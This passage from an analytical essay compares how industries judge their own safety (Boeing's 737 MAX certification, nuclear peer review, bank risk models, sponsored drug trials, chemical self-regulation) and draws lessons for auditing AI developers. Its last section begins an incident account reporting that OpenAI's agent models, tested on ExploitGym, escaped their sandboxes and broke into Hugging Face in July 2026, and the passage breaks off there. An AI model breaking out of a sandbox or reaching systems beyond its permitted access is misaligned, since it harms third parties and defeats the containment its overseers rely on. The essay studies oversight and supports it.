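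Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, the gap can't be due to lawyers choosing sympathetic experts or experts choosing sympathetic lawyers. In real cases these choices could add to the bias. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. The eighteen tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for anyone.

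Later experiments have produced weaker results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each of them that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers, or the court had hired them. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the alleged victim's lawyers. Half of the participants used a structured method for comparing rival explanations, which made no significant difference.

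An AI reviewer could reach a defensible verdict and still show the same kind of bias by giving reassuring results more space than worrying ones. A company that checked only the verdict would miss this. Researchers could look for it by giving AI reviewers identical test logs, telling half that the developer had hired them and half that a regulator had, and comparing what each group emphasized.

### Disclosing the conflict

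A simpler remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest without removing it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argue that disclosure can make matters worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment behind the argument, in which 147 students played a game with jars of coins.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Half of the students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more if they guessed its value accurately. The others were advisors, who could examine the jar closely and then suggest a value to an estimator. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of the game, a note in large bold type under the advice disclosed this conflict to the estimator.

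| Average per jar | Advisor paid for accuracy | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

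Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advice by $4 but widened the gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses by only about $2.50, so disclosure didn't make up for the extra exaggeration. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right only because guesses that were far too high cancelled out guesses that were far too low.

Cain suggests two reasons for the worse advice. Advisors who expect people to discount what they say may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The evidence that disclosure cost the estimators money is weaker than the evidence that it changed the advice, because the difference in their earnings just misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

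Cain ran a second experiment because students arguably know very little about jars of coins. This time, 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, with much better information and the same partner for four rounds. On average, advisors without a conflict suggested about $204,500, those with a secret conflict $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394.

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduced bias where advisors thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically obvious that the advisor is lying. In real life, people may not react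 to a disclosure. Maderer (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers*, describes a study in which telling journal reviewers about authors' conflicts did not affect the reviewers' assessments.

Anthropic makes this kind of disclosure when it concedes that commercial priorities can conflict with its safety work. The admission is honest, but readers can't tell from it how far to discount the company's risk reports. Publishing test results and methods is more useful, because outsiders can then look for errors in the reports instead of guessing how large they are.

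### Applying the results to AI

AI developers mostly choose their own outside reviewers, as the plants in Gujarat did. To copy the Gujarat reform, a government could make developers pay into a common fund, have an independent body assign reviewers at a fixed fee, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests.

Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms and hundreds of fairly similar plants, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a reviewer might need months to understand one company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's books, and the same would make sense here. However, a reviewer who stays longer could come to identify with the company. If a 15-minute talk with a lawyer can shift an expert's scores, a year in a developer's office might shift a reviewer's judgment further. A reviewer who feels responsible to the public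 may still resist better than an expert hired for one side of a trial.

Internal safety teams can't be independent in this way, because the company employs them. But a developer can stop product managers from choosing who tests their products, and have a second team repeat a random share of the tests without warning. Both steps would cost little compared with a training run.

The measurements will be harder to copy for AI. An engineer with the right equipment could determine whether a chimney's emissions were over the limit. A second team can re-check containment in much the same way, for example by testing whether a monitoring system catches a simulated attack, but no instrument can settle a disagreement between two teams about a model's honesty.

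Estimates of catastrophic risk are even harder to check. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, and the true figure is 1%. Even at 1%, there is about a 90% chance of having no catastrophe in ten years, so ten safe years would be very little evidence that the reviewer was right. Nobody could pay reviewers for the accuracy of such estimates the way Gujarat paid its auditors.

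Planting faults is a partial substitute. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could have someone open a network connection in a test environment, or train a small model to have a hidden bad behavior, and pay reviewers more for finding the fault. This would expose reviewers who weren't looking, but it would reveal less about whether reviewers could find a danger that nobody had thought to plant.

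Honest reports are also of limited use unless someone can act on them. Gujarat's worst polluters reduced their pollution under a regulator that had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. If a reviewer finds a serious fault in an AI model and only the developer can stop the work, better auditing will inform the public better but may not change what the developer does.

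## Accident investigations in aviation and nuclear power

Gujarat's regulator could cut off a polluter's utilities, but it relied on auditors the polluter had hired. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is in a similar position. No airliner can carry passengers until the FAA certifies its design, but the manufacturer's employees do much of the certification work. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators then examined the plane's certification records.

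### Boeing employees working for the regulator

Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a company set up a unit of employees who review designs, witness tests and decide whether parts of an aircraft comply with federal rules. The company pays them, but in this work they are supposed to represent the FAA. The agency has to keep some decisions for itself, such as approving exemptions and unproven technologies.

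The FAA used to delegate certification work mainly to individual engineers, each with an FAA adviser. In 2009, Boeing moved to Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and the FAA began overseeing the ODA unit as a whole instead of supervising each engineer. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA office responsible for Boeing had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee a unit of about 1,500 people, according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

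The FAA and Boeing divided the certification of the 737 MAX into 93 plans. The FAA at first kept 58 but handed over more as the project went on. By 2016 Boeing's unit had 87% of the certification work, including the flight controls, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The official explanation is that the FAA had grown more confident in the design. A former FAA engineer told HeraldNet that managers kept pressing technical staff to give up more of the work. When the staff ran out of time to review a document, managers sometimes signed it themselves or sent it back to Boeing to review.

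### How MCAS changed

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor detected that the plane was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

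The fullest account of what Boeing knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four members of Boeing's ODA unit knew about the test. The rules didn't require Boeing to disclose it, and the committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

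In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system that older 737s already had. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A member of the ODA unit agreed with the plan.

Members of the unit raised the right concerns. In 2015 one asked whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS, and in 2016 one asked whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing didn't deal with these concerns properly, and the 2016 concern never reached the FAA. After the crashes, the FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands first among the plane's safety issues.

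In March 2016, the two managers in charge of the MAX approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

FAA test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they did not, according to AIN (2020). Gates reports that Boeing also mentioned the change in briefings to FAA staff but played down its significance. Boeing submitted its formal risk assessment only a few months before certification, timing that FAA managers called normal, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control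 system, report finds*. The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

### Schedule and training costs

Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and it wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without paying for simulator training. In 2013, managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator that the Boeing 787 already had, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training. A prominent new flight-control system could also have required that training, which gave Boeing a commercial reason to call MCAS an extension of an existing system.

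Boeing's senior managers kept a clock in their conference room counting down to the plane's first power-up and first flight. After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. The options rewarded the part of his job that was easy to measure, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the ODA members who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Yet according to The National, the inspector general's timeline of the certification listed all formally reported cases as "satisfactorily addressed". Both could be true, because the formal record would leave out pressure that people were afraid to report.

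Commercial pressure doesn't explain everything, because the FAA shared Boeing's central assumption that pilots would treat an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they had trained for. The response on the Lion Air plane's second-to-last flight roughly matched that assumption. When a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain left this out of the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea.

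### Whether delegation was to blame

The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and that Boeing had captured its regulator. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also by Democratic staff, drew on seven whistleblowers from the FAA and industry. It puts much of the blame on the FAA's move from supervising individual engineers to overseeing a company's system.

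A committee of five aviation experts, appointed by the transportation secretary, defended delegation in the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), calling it "appropriate and effective" and warning against dismantling it. The FAA had about 1,340 staff in its certification service and about 7,500 outside designees, and the committee argued that a regulator working alone would delay new designs and fall behind industry's expertise. It also noted that the FAA had spent several years reviewing the flight controls before delegating them, and that the agency's own pilots had tested MCAS. But the committee described its work as "collaborative, not investigatory" and relied heavily on people who work within the system.

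The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had left the FAA with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify which changes to an older model were significant, and Boeing didn't identify MCAS as one. As with the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, the developer's own estimate of the danger determined how closely anyone examined the system. The inspector general also found that the ODA structure did not make Boeing's unit independent enough.

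Keeping the MCAS work inside the FAA would probably not have prevented the crashes. An FAA engineer would have started from the same misleading description, and a manufacturer has reason to play down a new system whoever certifies it. The FAA also made serious mistakes with decisions it had never delegated. In December 2018, its own risk assessment projected at least 15 more crashes if nobody fixed the MAX, according to a victim's father's Senate testimony, *Statement of Michael Stumo* (Stumo, 2020). The FAA grounded the plane only after the second crash, and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

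But delegation did affect who heard the warnings. The people who questioned the single sensor and the repeated activations were supposed to represent the FAA, but they raised their concerns with Boeing. If each had answered to an FAA adviser, as under the older system, the agency would have been more likely to find out. This is a good argument against how ODA worked at Boeing, though not against all delegation. The FAA might still have ignored the warnings. According to a whistleblower in the Senate Commerce Committee's report, an FAA engineer had told managers that the 787's lithium-ion battery needed a fireproof enclosure. The FAA required a steel box only after battery fires had grounded the plane.

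### Accidents without a denominator

Accident investigators can trace a warning through an organization and find where it stopped. They can't show how often delegation works, because planes that don't crash don't get the same scrutiny. Hindsight also makes some warnings look clearer than they were. Boeing's files probably contain many concerns that turned out not to matter, and an engineer in 2016 would have had to tell them apart from the ones that did.

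The Special Committee tried to show the wider safety record by noting that deaths on US air carriers had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. With about a billion passengers a year, that is roughly six deaths. The figure excludes the 346 deaths in the two MAX crashes, which happened in that fiscal year but on foreign airlines. The lower rate reflects better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, as well as certification.

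The FAA certified both the 787 and the MAX under ODA and later had to ground both. But two planes are too few to give a failure rate for delegated certification, and the FAA has not certified a comparable set of modern American airliners without delegating. Near misses would provide more evidence, but many go unrecorded. If the Lion Air plane had also landed safely the next day, investigators might never have learned what the off-duty pilot did.

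### Taking authority back and returning it

In 2018, Congress told the FAA to move towards "full utilization" of delegation. In December 2020, it kept delegation but added safeguards through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires the FAA to approve each ODA member and assign advisers who can speak to them directly. The FAA may not delegate work on safety-critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to those features. The law also gives manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection.

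Putting the law into practice was slower. The Senate Commerce Committee found in late 2021 that the FAA had missed the deadline for reviewing whether it had enough engineers. An earlier investigation by the committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Those tests were part of the effort to return the MAX to service, when Boeing was under intense scrutiny.

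Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation after the crashes, according to DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021), and the crashes and grounding cost it over $20 billion in all. A second sensor would surely have cost less, so even a company that cared only about profit would have had reason to add one. The threat of liability and lost business doesn't help much if managers believe the accident won't happen.

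The FAA also took back the separate power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual plane is safe to fly as it leaves the factory. It stopped letting Boeing issue them for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. A government inspector's signature on the certificate did not guarantee a sound plane. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because the plane had left the factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place.

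In September 2025, Boeing regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates for some planes, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. The FAA (2026) extended the power to all MAX and 787 planes from July 20, 2026, because eight months of data had shown comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's.

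Comparing alternating weeks is better than relying on Boeing's assurances, and other regulators could copy the method. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and had a strong incentive to behave well while it was trying to win the power back. Gujarat's unannounced re-checks were a harder test. The comparison also concerned how well Boeing was building planes, while the problem with MCAS was its design.

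The FAA has been more careful about delegating design work. When it certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. Certification took almost a decade, compared with five years for the first MAX. Some of that time was spent redesigning parts of the plane, so closer oversight explains only part of the delay.

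### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979, equipment faults and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Industry leaders responded within six months by forming the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates every US nuclear plant. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) describes how INPO's staff visit a plant with experienced people from other companies and compare its performance with a standard of excellence that goes beyond the legal minimum. INPO then briefs the company's chief executive and, if the company doesn't act, goes to its board. This pressure can lead to new management or even a shutdown.

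The reports are confidential, but other chief executives hear about the results. They meet several times a year and must attend a meeting to discuss plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about its coal plants.

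Some operators resisted INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. The utilities had a strong reason to accept this, because they recognized that any one company's actions affected them all, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Wallace, a former nuclear executive, notes that the industry cancelled 100 planned plants after Three Mile Island.

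Operators also share the cost of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all the reactors must contribute, up to a legal cap. With 95 reactors, $9.5 billion in costs above the insurance would come to $100 million per reactor. INPO's ratings affect what each plant pays for insurance. Pooling gives every operator a reason to worry about the worst plant and raises far more money than one company might have. The public may still bear losses above the cap, so Shavell's problem remains.

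The NRC inspects plants, enforces federal rules and can revoke licences, a power INPO lacks. It also endorses some of INPO's programmes. Claims Journal credits INPO's success to chief executives and peer review, not to federal power. That may be right, but INPO has always had a regulator behind it. NEI, the industry's trade association, now wants the NRC to streamline its inspections and meet companies' schedules, which would leave more for INPO to do.

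Since the 1980s, a typical nuclear plant has gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, according to Wallace, and from 63% of its maximum output to 91%. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but its contribution is hard to measure because its reports are confidential and because regulation, technology and plant ownership changed over the same period. Safety and profit also go together unusually well in nuclear power, because a plant that rarely shuts down sells more electricity.

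The critic Devanney calls INPO bloated and objects that it never weighs safety against cost. He says a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. If he is right, INPO is too cautious, unlike Gujarat's auditors, who were too lenient. That would make sense, because a plant's competitors gain nothing from passing its inspection if they may have to pay for its accident.

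Unlike nuclear utilities, AI developers have no common pool for paying claims. A developer could also win customers from a rival that had an accident, which a utility with a regional monopoly could not easily do. An AI industry self-regulator would therefore have less power over its members than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has over its own, unless a law made developers share the cost of one another's failures.

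## Statistical studies of industries that judge their own safety

Economists can follow hundreds of companies for years, so unlike accident investigators, they can study both companies that judged their own safety well and those that judged it badly. Duflo and colleagues assigned companies at random in Gujarat, but economists can rarely do that and must find a fair comparison some other way. Most disputes in this research are about whether those comparisons are fair.

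### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank funds its loans partly with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators typically require capital worth 8% of the bank's loans, with each loan weighted by its risk. Under Basel I, the first international agreement on these rules, every loan in a broad category had the same weight. Basel II let banks use their own models, as Plosser and Santos (2014) explain in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*. The bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default, how much of the loan it would then lose, and how much the borrower would owe at the time. A formula turns these estimates into a risk weight.

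Suppose a bank lends €1 billion to companies that each have a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. With standard assumptions for the other inputs, the Basel II formula gives a risk weight of about 115%, so the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of €1.15 billion, or €92 million. If the bank estimates the chance of default at 1% instead, the weight falls to about 92% and it needs only €74 million. The loans are no safer, but the lower estimate frees €18 million of capital, enough to support about €240 million of further lending.

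*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual loans in Germany to test whether banks understate risk when their own models help determine how much capital they must hold. German banks moved to this system in stages, which allowed a comparison of loans under the old and new rules. An earlier version of the paper found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. Loans made under the new rules defaulted more often than those made under the old ones, yet had lower risk weights. The banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

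A recession could make honest estimates look too low, but it wouldn't explain the higher interest rates. It also wouldn't easily explain why banks that gained more from low estimates understated risk more. The comparison of default rates assumes that loans under the two systems were otherwise similar.

Plosser and Santos avoided that assumption by studying syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. These banks should all estimate roughly the same chance that the borrower will default. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, with differences of up to one percentage point across a whole portfolio. The pattern held when they compared each bank with itself as its capital changed, so it wasn't just that some banks always had worse models.

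In the published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (2018), Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks' risk estimates were less closely related to the price of the loan, so they probably contained less information. This is evidence against the possibility that the low-capital banks were accurate and the others too pessimistic, which the disagreement between banks could not rule out by itself. The bias was also greater for large, risky and opaque loans, where a supervisor would have most trouble proving an estimate wrong.

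An AI developer that rates a model below a threshold in its own safety framework can then use lighter safeguards. Researchers studying banks could detect understated risk because some borrowers eventually default and because several banks rate the same borrower. A regulator could similarly have several teams rate the same AI model separately, but it would have no equivalent of default records for catastrophes that haven't happened.

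In a summary of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* for the Cato Institute, a think tank, Behn and colleagues say they prefer simpler and more transparent rules. A fixed risk weight ignores differences between borrowers, but a bank can't lower it by changing its model.

### Drug trials that manufacturers pay for

Pharmaceutical companies pay for many of the trials that determine whether doctors use their drugs. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues reviewed research on these trials for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored trials were about 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. An earlier version of the review also showed that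 such trials were less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

The sponsored trials did about as well as other trials on standard checks of research quality, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment.

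A company can run a drug trial perfectly and still bias the evidence in ways that a reader who checks only how the trial was carried out will miss. For example, it can test its drug against a placebo instead of the best existing treatment, or against too low a dose of a rival drug. It can measure something the drug is likely to improve, or end the trial before side effects appear. It can also publish only its successful trials.

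Sponsors usually handle the data too. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. Only one trial had its data entered by academic authors without help from the sponsor or its contractors.

Openness about methods doesn't seem to solve the problem of bias towards sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. They favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public protocol (the trial's detailed plan) and 84% of those without one. That difference could be chance, but it gives no evidence that publishing the plan reduced the bias.

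Sponsored trials probably test more promising drugs than independent trials do. A company has good reason to pay for a large trial only if it already expects the drug to work, while a public funder might test a drug that is less likely to work. Comparing trials within one class of drugs, as researchers often do, reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. Some of the 27% therefore probably comes from companies' good judgement about which drugs to test.

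An AI developer could likewise run a hacking test without error but give the model too little time or too few tools to show what it can do. An outside reviewer who only checks the results would approve the test. The reviewer would need to help design the test to catch the problem.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that all its members had to adopt.

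The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress each year, and nobody outside had to check. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but hadn't expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox (2000) studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its size and type of production. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996.

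Members were dirtier than expected when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants. After 1990, the yearly rate at which companies cut their total toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have hidden bad companies by making them look like good ones to outsiders.

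Companies that join a voluntary programme may differ from those that don't in ways the data can't capture. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference associated with membership was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this was a weak test. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

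Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tackled the problem by studying companies with several plants. If Dow Chemical is under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it is more likely to join Responsible Care, but that pressure shouldn't directly affect pollution at its plant in Louisiana. If companies under this kind of pressure pollute less at their other plants, the programme is probably the reason. They found that membership instead raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, in an industry where pollution was falling by about 4% a year.

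That estimate depends heavily on the method. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7–9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. The draft also reports that air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and 2.6% at others, before adjustment for differences between them. An association could have used those raw figures to advertise its success. The method would also wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to the programme if Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana.

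The same researchers found the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. When they matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but they found a benefit with both methods. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and stops its production, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. That would explain why the companies took the safety codes more seriously than the pollution codes.

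In 2005 the association made outside certification mandatory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. Certification may have had effects too small to detect. But a certifier who checks whether a company follows a code can't do much about pollution if the code sets no limit on it. An AI reviewer who only confirms that a developer followed its own safety framework would have the same problem if the framework were weak.

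### Companies that promise to police themselves

The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to study which US industrial plants kept their promises to police themselves.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep them. One explanation is that a company under threat promises whatever will make the threat go away, while a company that volunteers already means to improve, and inspections keep it from lapsing.

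In a companion study, Toffel and Short found that plants that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events causing toxic pollution. The improvement appeared only at plants with clean records, according to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). Regulators also scrutinized these plants less. That saves inspectors' time, but if companies keep their promises because they are watched, rewarding a promise with fewer inspections may make them less likely to keep it.

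These plants chose whether to make a promise, so those with clean records might have improved anyway. Surveillance isn't random either, because regulators watch most closely where they expect trouble. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement. For AI, their results suggest giving more freedom to developers with good records while continuing to inspect them. The results also suggest that self-policing will work worst at the developers that most need to improve.

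### Nuclear plants under profit-seeking owners

Starting in the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices, which gave them a stronger incentive to cut costs. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at nuclear plants that were sold with changes at those that weren't. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the plants also generated more electricity. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), a summary for general readers, she wrote more cautiously that safety hadn't worsened and may have improved.

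The likely reason is that an unplanned shutdown is expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $40 per megawatt-hour, a day offline costs its owner $960,000 in sales. Stopping saves little, because fuel is a small part of a nuclear plant's costs and the owner still has to pay the staff. A utility with regulated prices could often still recover its costs from customers, but the new owners couldn't, so they had more reason to pay for maintenance that prevented breakdowns.

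*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) re-examined the evidence on unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, Lei and Tsai found a much smaller effect of deregulation. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only earlier years. Hausman published a comment on the paper in the same journal. The claim that profit-seeking owners made plants safer now looks weak, but the replication doesn't suggest that they made plants more dangerous.

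Emergency shutdowns are also the kind of safety problem that owners would have the most financial reason to avoid. An owner who kept a reactor running when it should have stopped might have an excellent record until a serious accident. No US reactor had a meltdown after the sales, but meltdowns are so rare that even a large increase in the risk could have gone unnoticed.

Other measures depend on managers reporting honestly. French operators must report minor safety incidents, but managers may have financial reasons not to, according to *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*. A plant with few reported incidents may therefore be safe, or its managers may be underreporting.

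### What separates the good results from the bad

Companies seem to judge their own safety better when outsiders can measure the outcome, when failure harms the company itself, and when outsiders can credibly threaten to punish the company. The industries differ on all three conditions.

| Activity | Can outsiders measure the outcome? | Who pays for failure? | Who can punish it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
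| Bank lending | Yes, after loans default | Shareholders, then often taxpayers | Supervisors, if they can prove an estimate is too low | Banks understated risk |
| Drug trials | Partly | Patients, and sometimes the company | Drug regulators | Results favoured sponsors |
| Chemical pollution | Mostly through companies' own reports | Largely the neighbours | Regulators, but hardly ever the association | No better, perhaps worse |
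| Chemical accidents | Yes | The company, workers and neighbours | Regulators, but hardly ever the association | Fewer accidents |
| Plants that police themselves | Partly | Largely the neighbours | Regulators, who may then inspect less | Better only at plants with clean records |
| Nuclear power | Shutdowns, but not the risk of a meltdown | The owner, for shutdowns | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No worse under profit-seeking owners |

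The two results from Responsible Care are the most informative comparison because they come from the same programme in the same years. Companies had fewer accidents, which harm the company directly, but didn't reduce pollution, which mostly harms other people. Accidents are also harder to hide than pollution, so the harm to the company may not be the whole explanation.

The effect of an outside threat is harder to isolate, because nuclear owners had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns and also faced a federal regulator that could close their plants. The quality of that regulator still matters. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that doubling inspectors' experience raised nuclear staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. The gain is small, but they estimate that it would save the industry about $1.2 billion a year in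 lost revenue.

When an AI model deletes customers' files or crashes their systems, its developer has incentives like a nuclear operator's, because customers notice and can leave. The developer can also lose time after a failure, as OpenAI did when it stopped training its most capable models in September 2026. But preventing faults usually lets a reactor owner keep selling electricity, while looking for them often forces an AI developer to delay a sale. If a fault would mostly harm people who aren't customers, the developer's incentives are closer to those of a chemical company deciding how much to pollute.

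## Incident records of containment decisions at AI developers

OpenAI had at least three warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. As far as its own accounts show, it didn't stop the work after the first two and stopped for only two days after the third. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report it published the same day in August.

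The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. In June and July, OpenAI tested them on ExploitGym, where an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI didn't intend them to reach the internet or communicate with one another.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
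|---|---|---|
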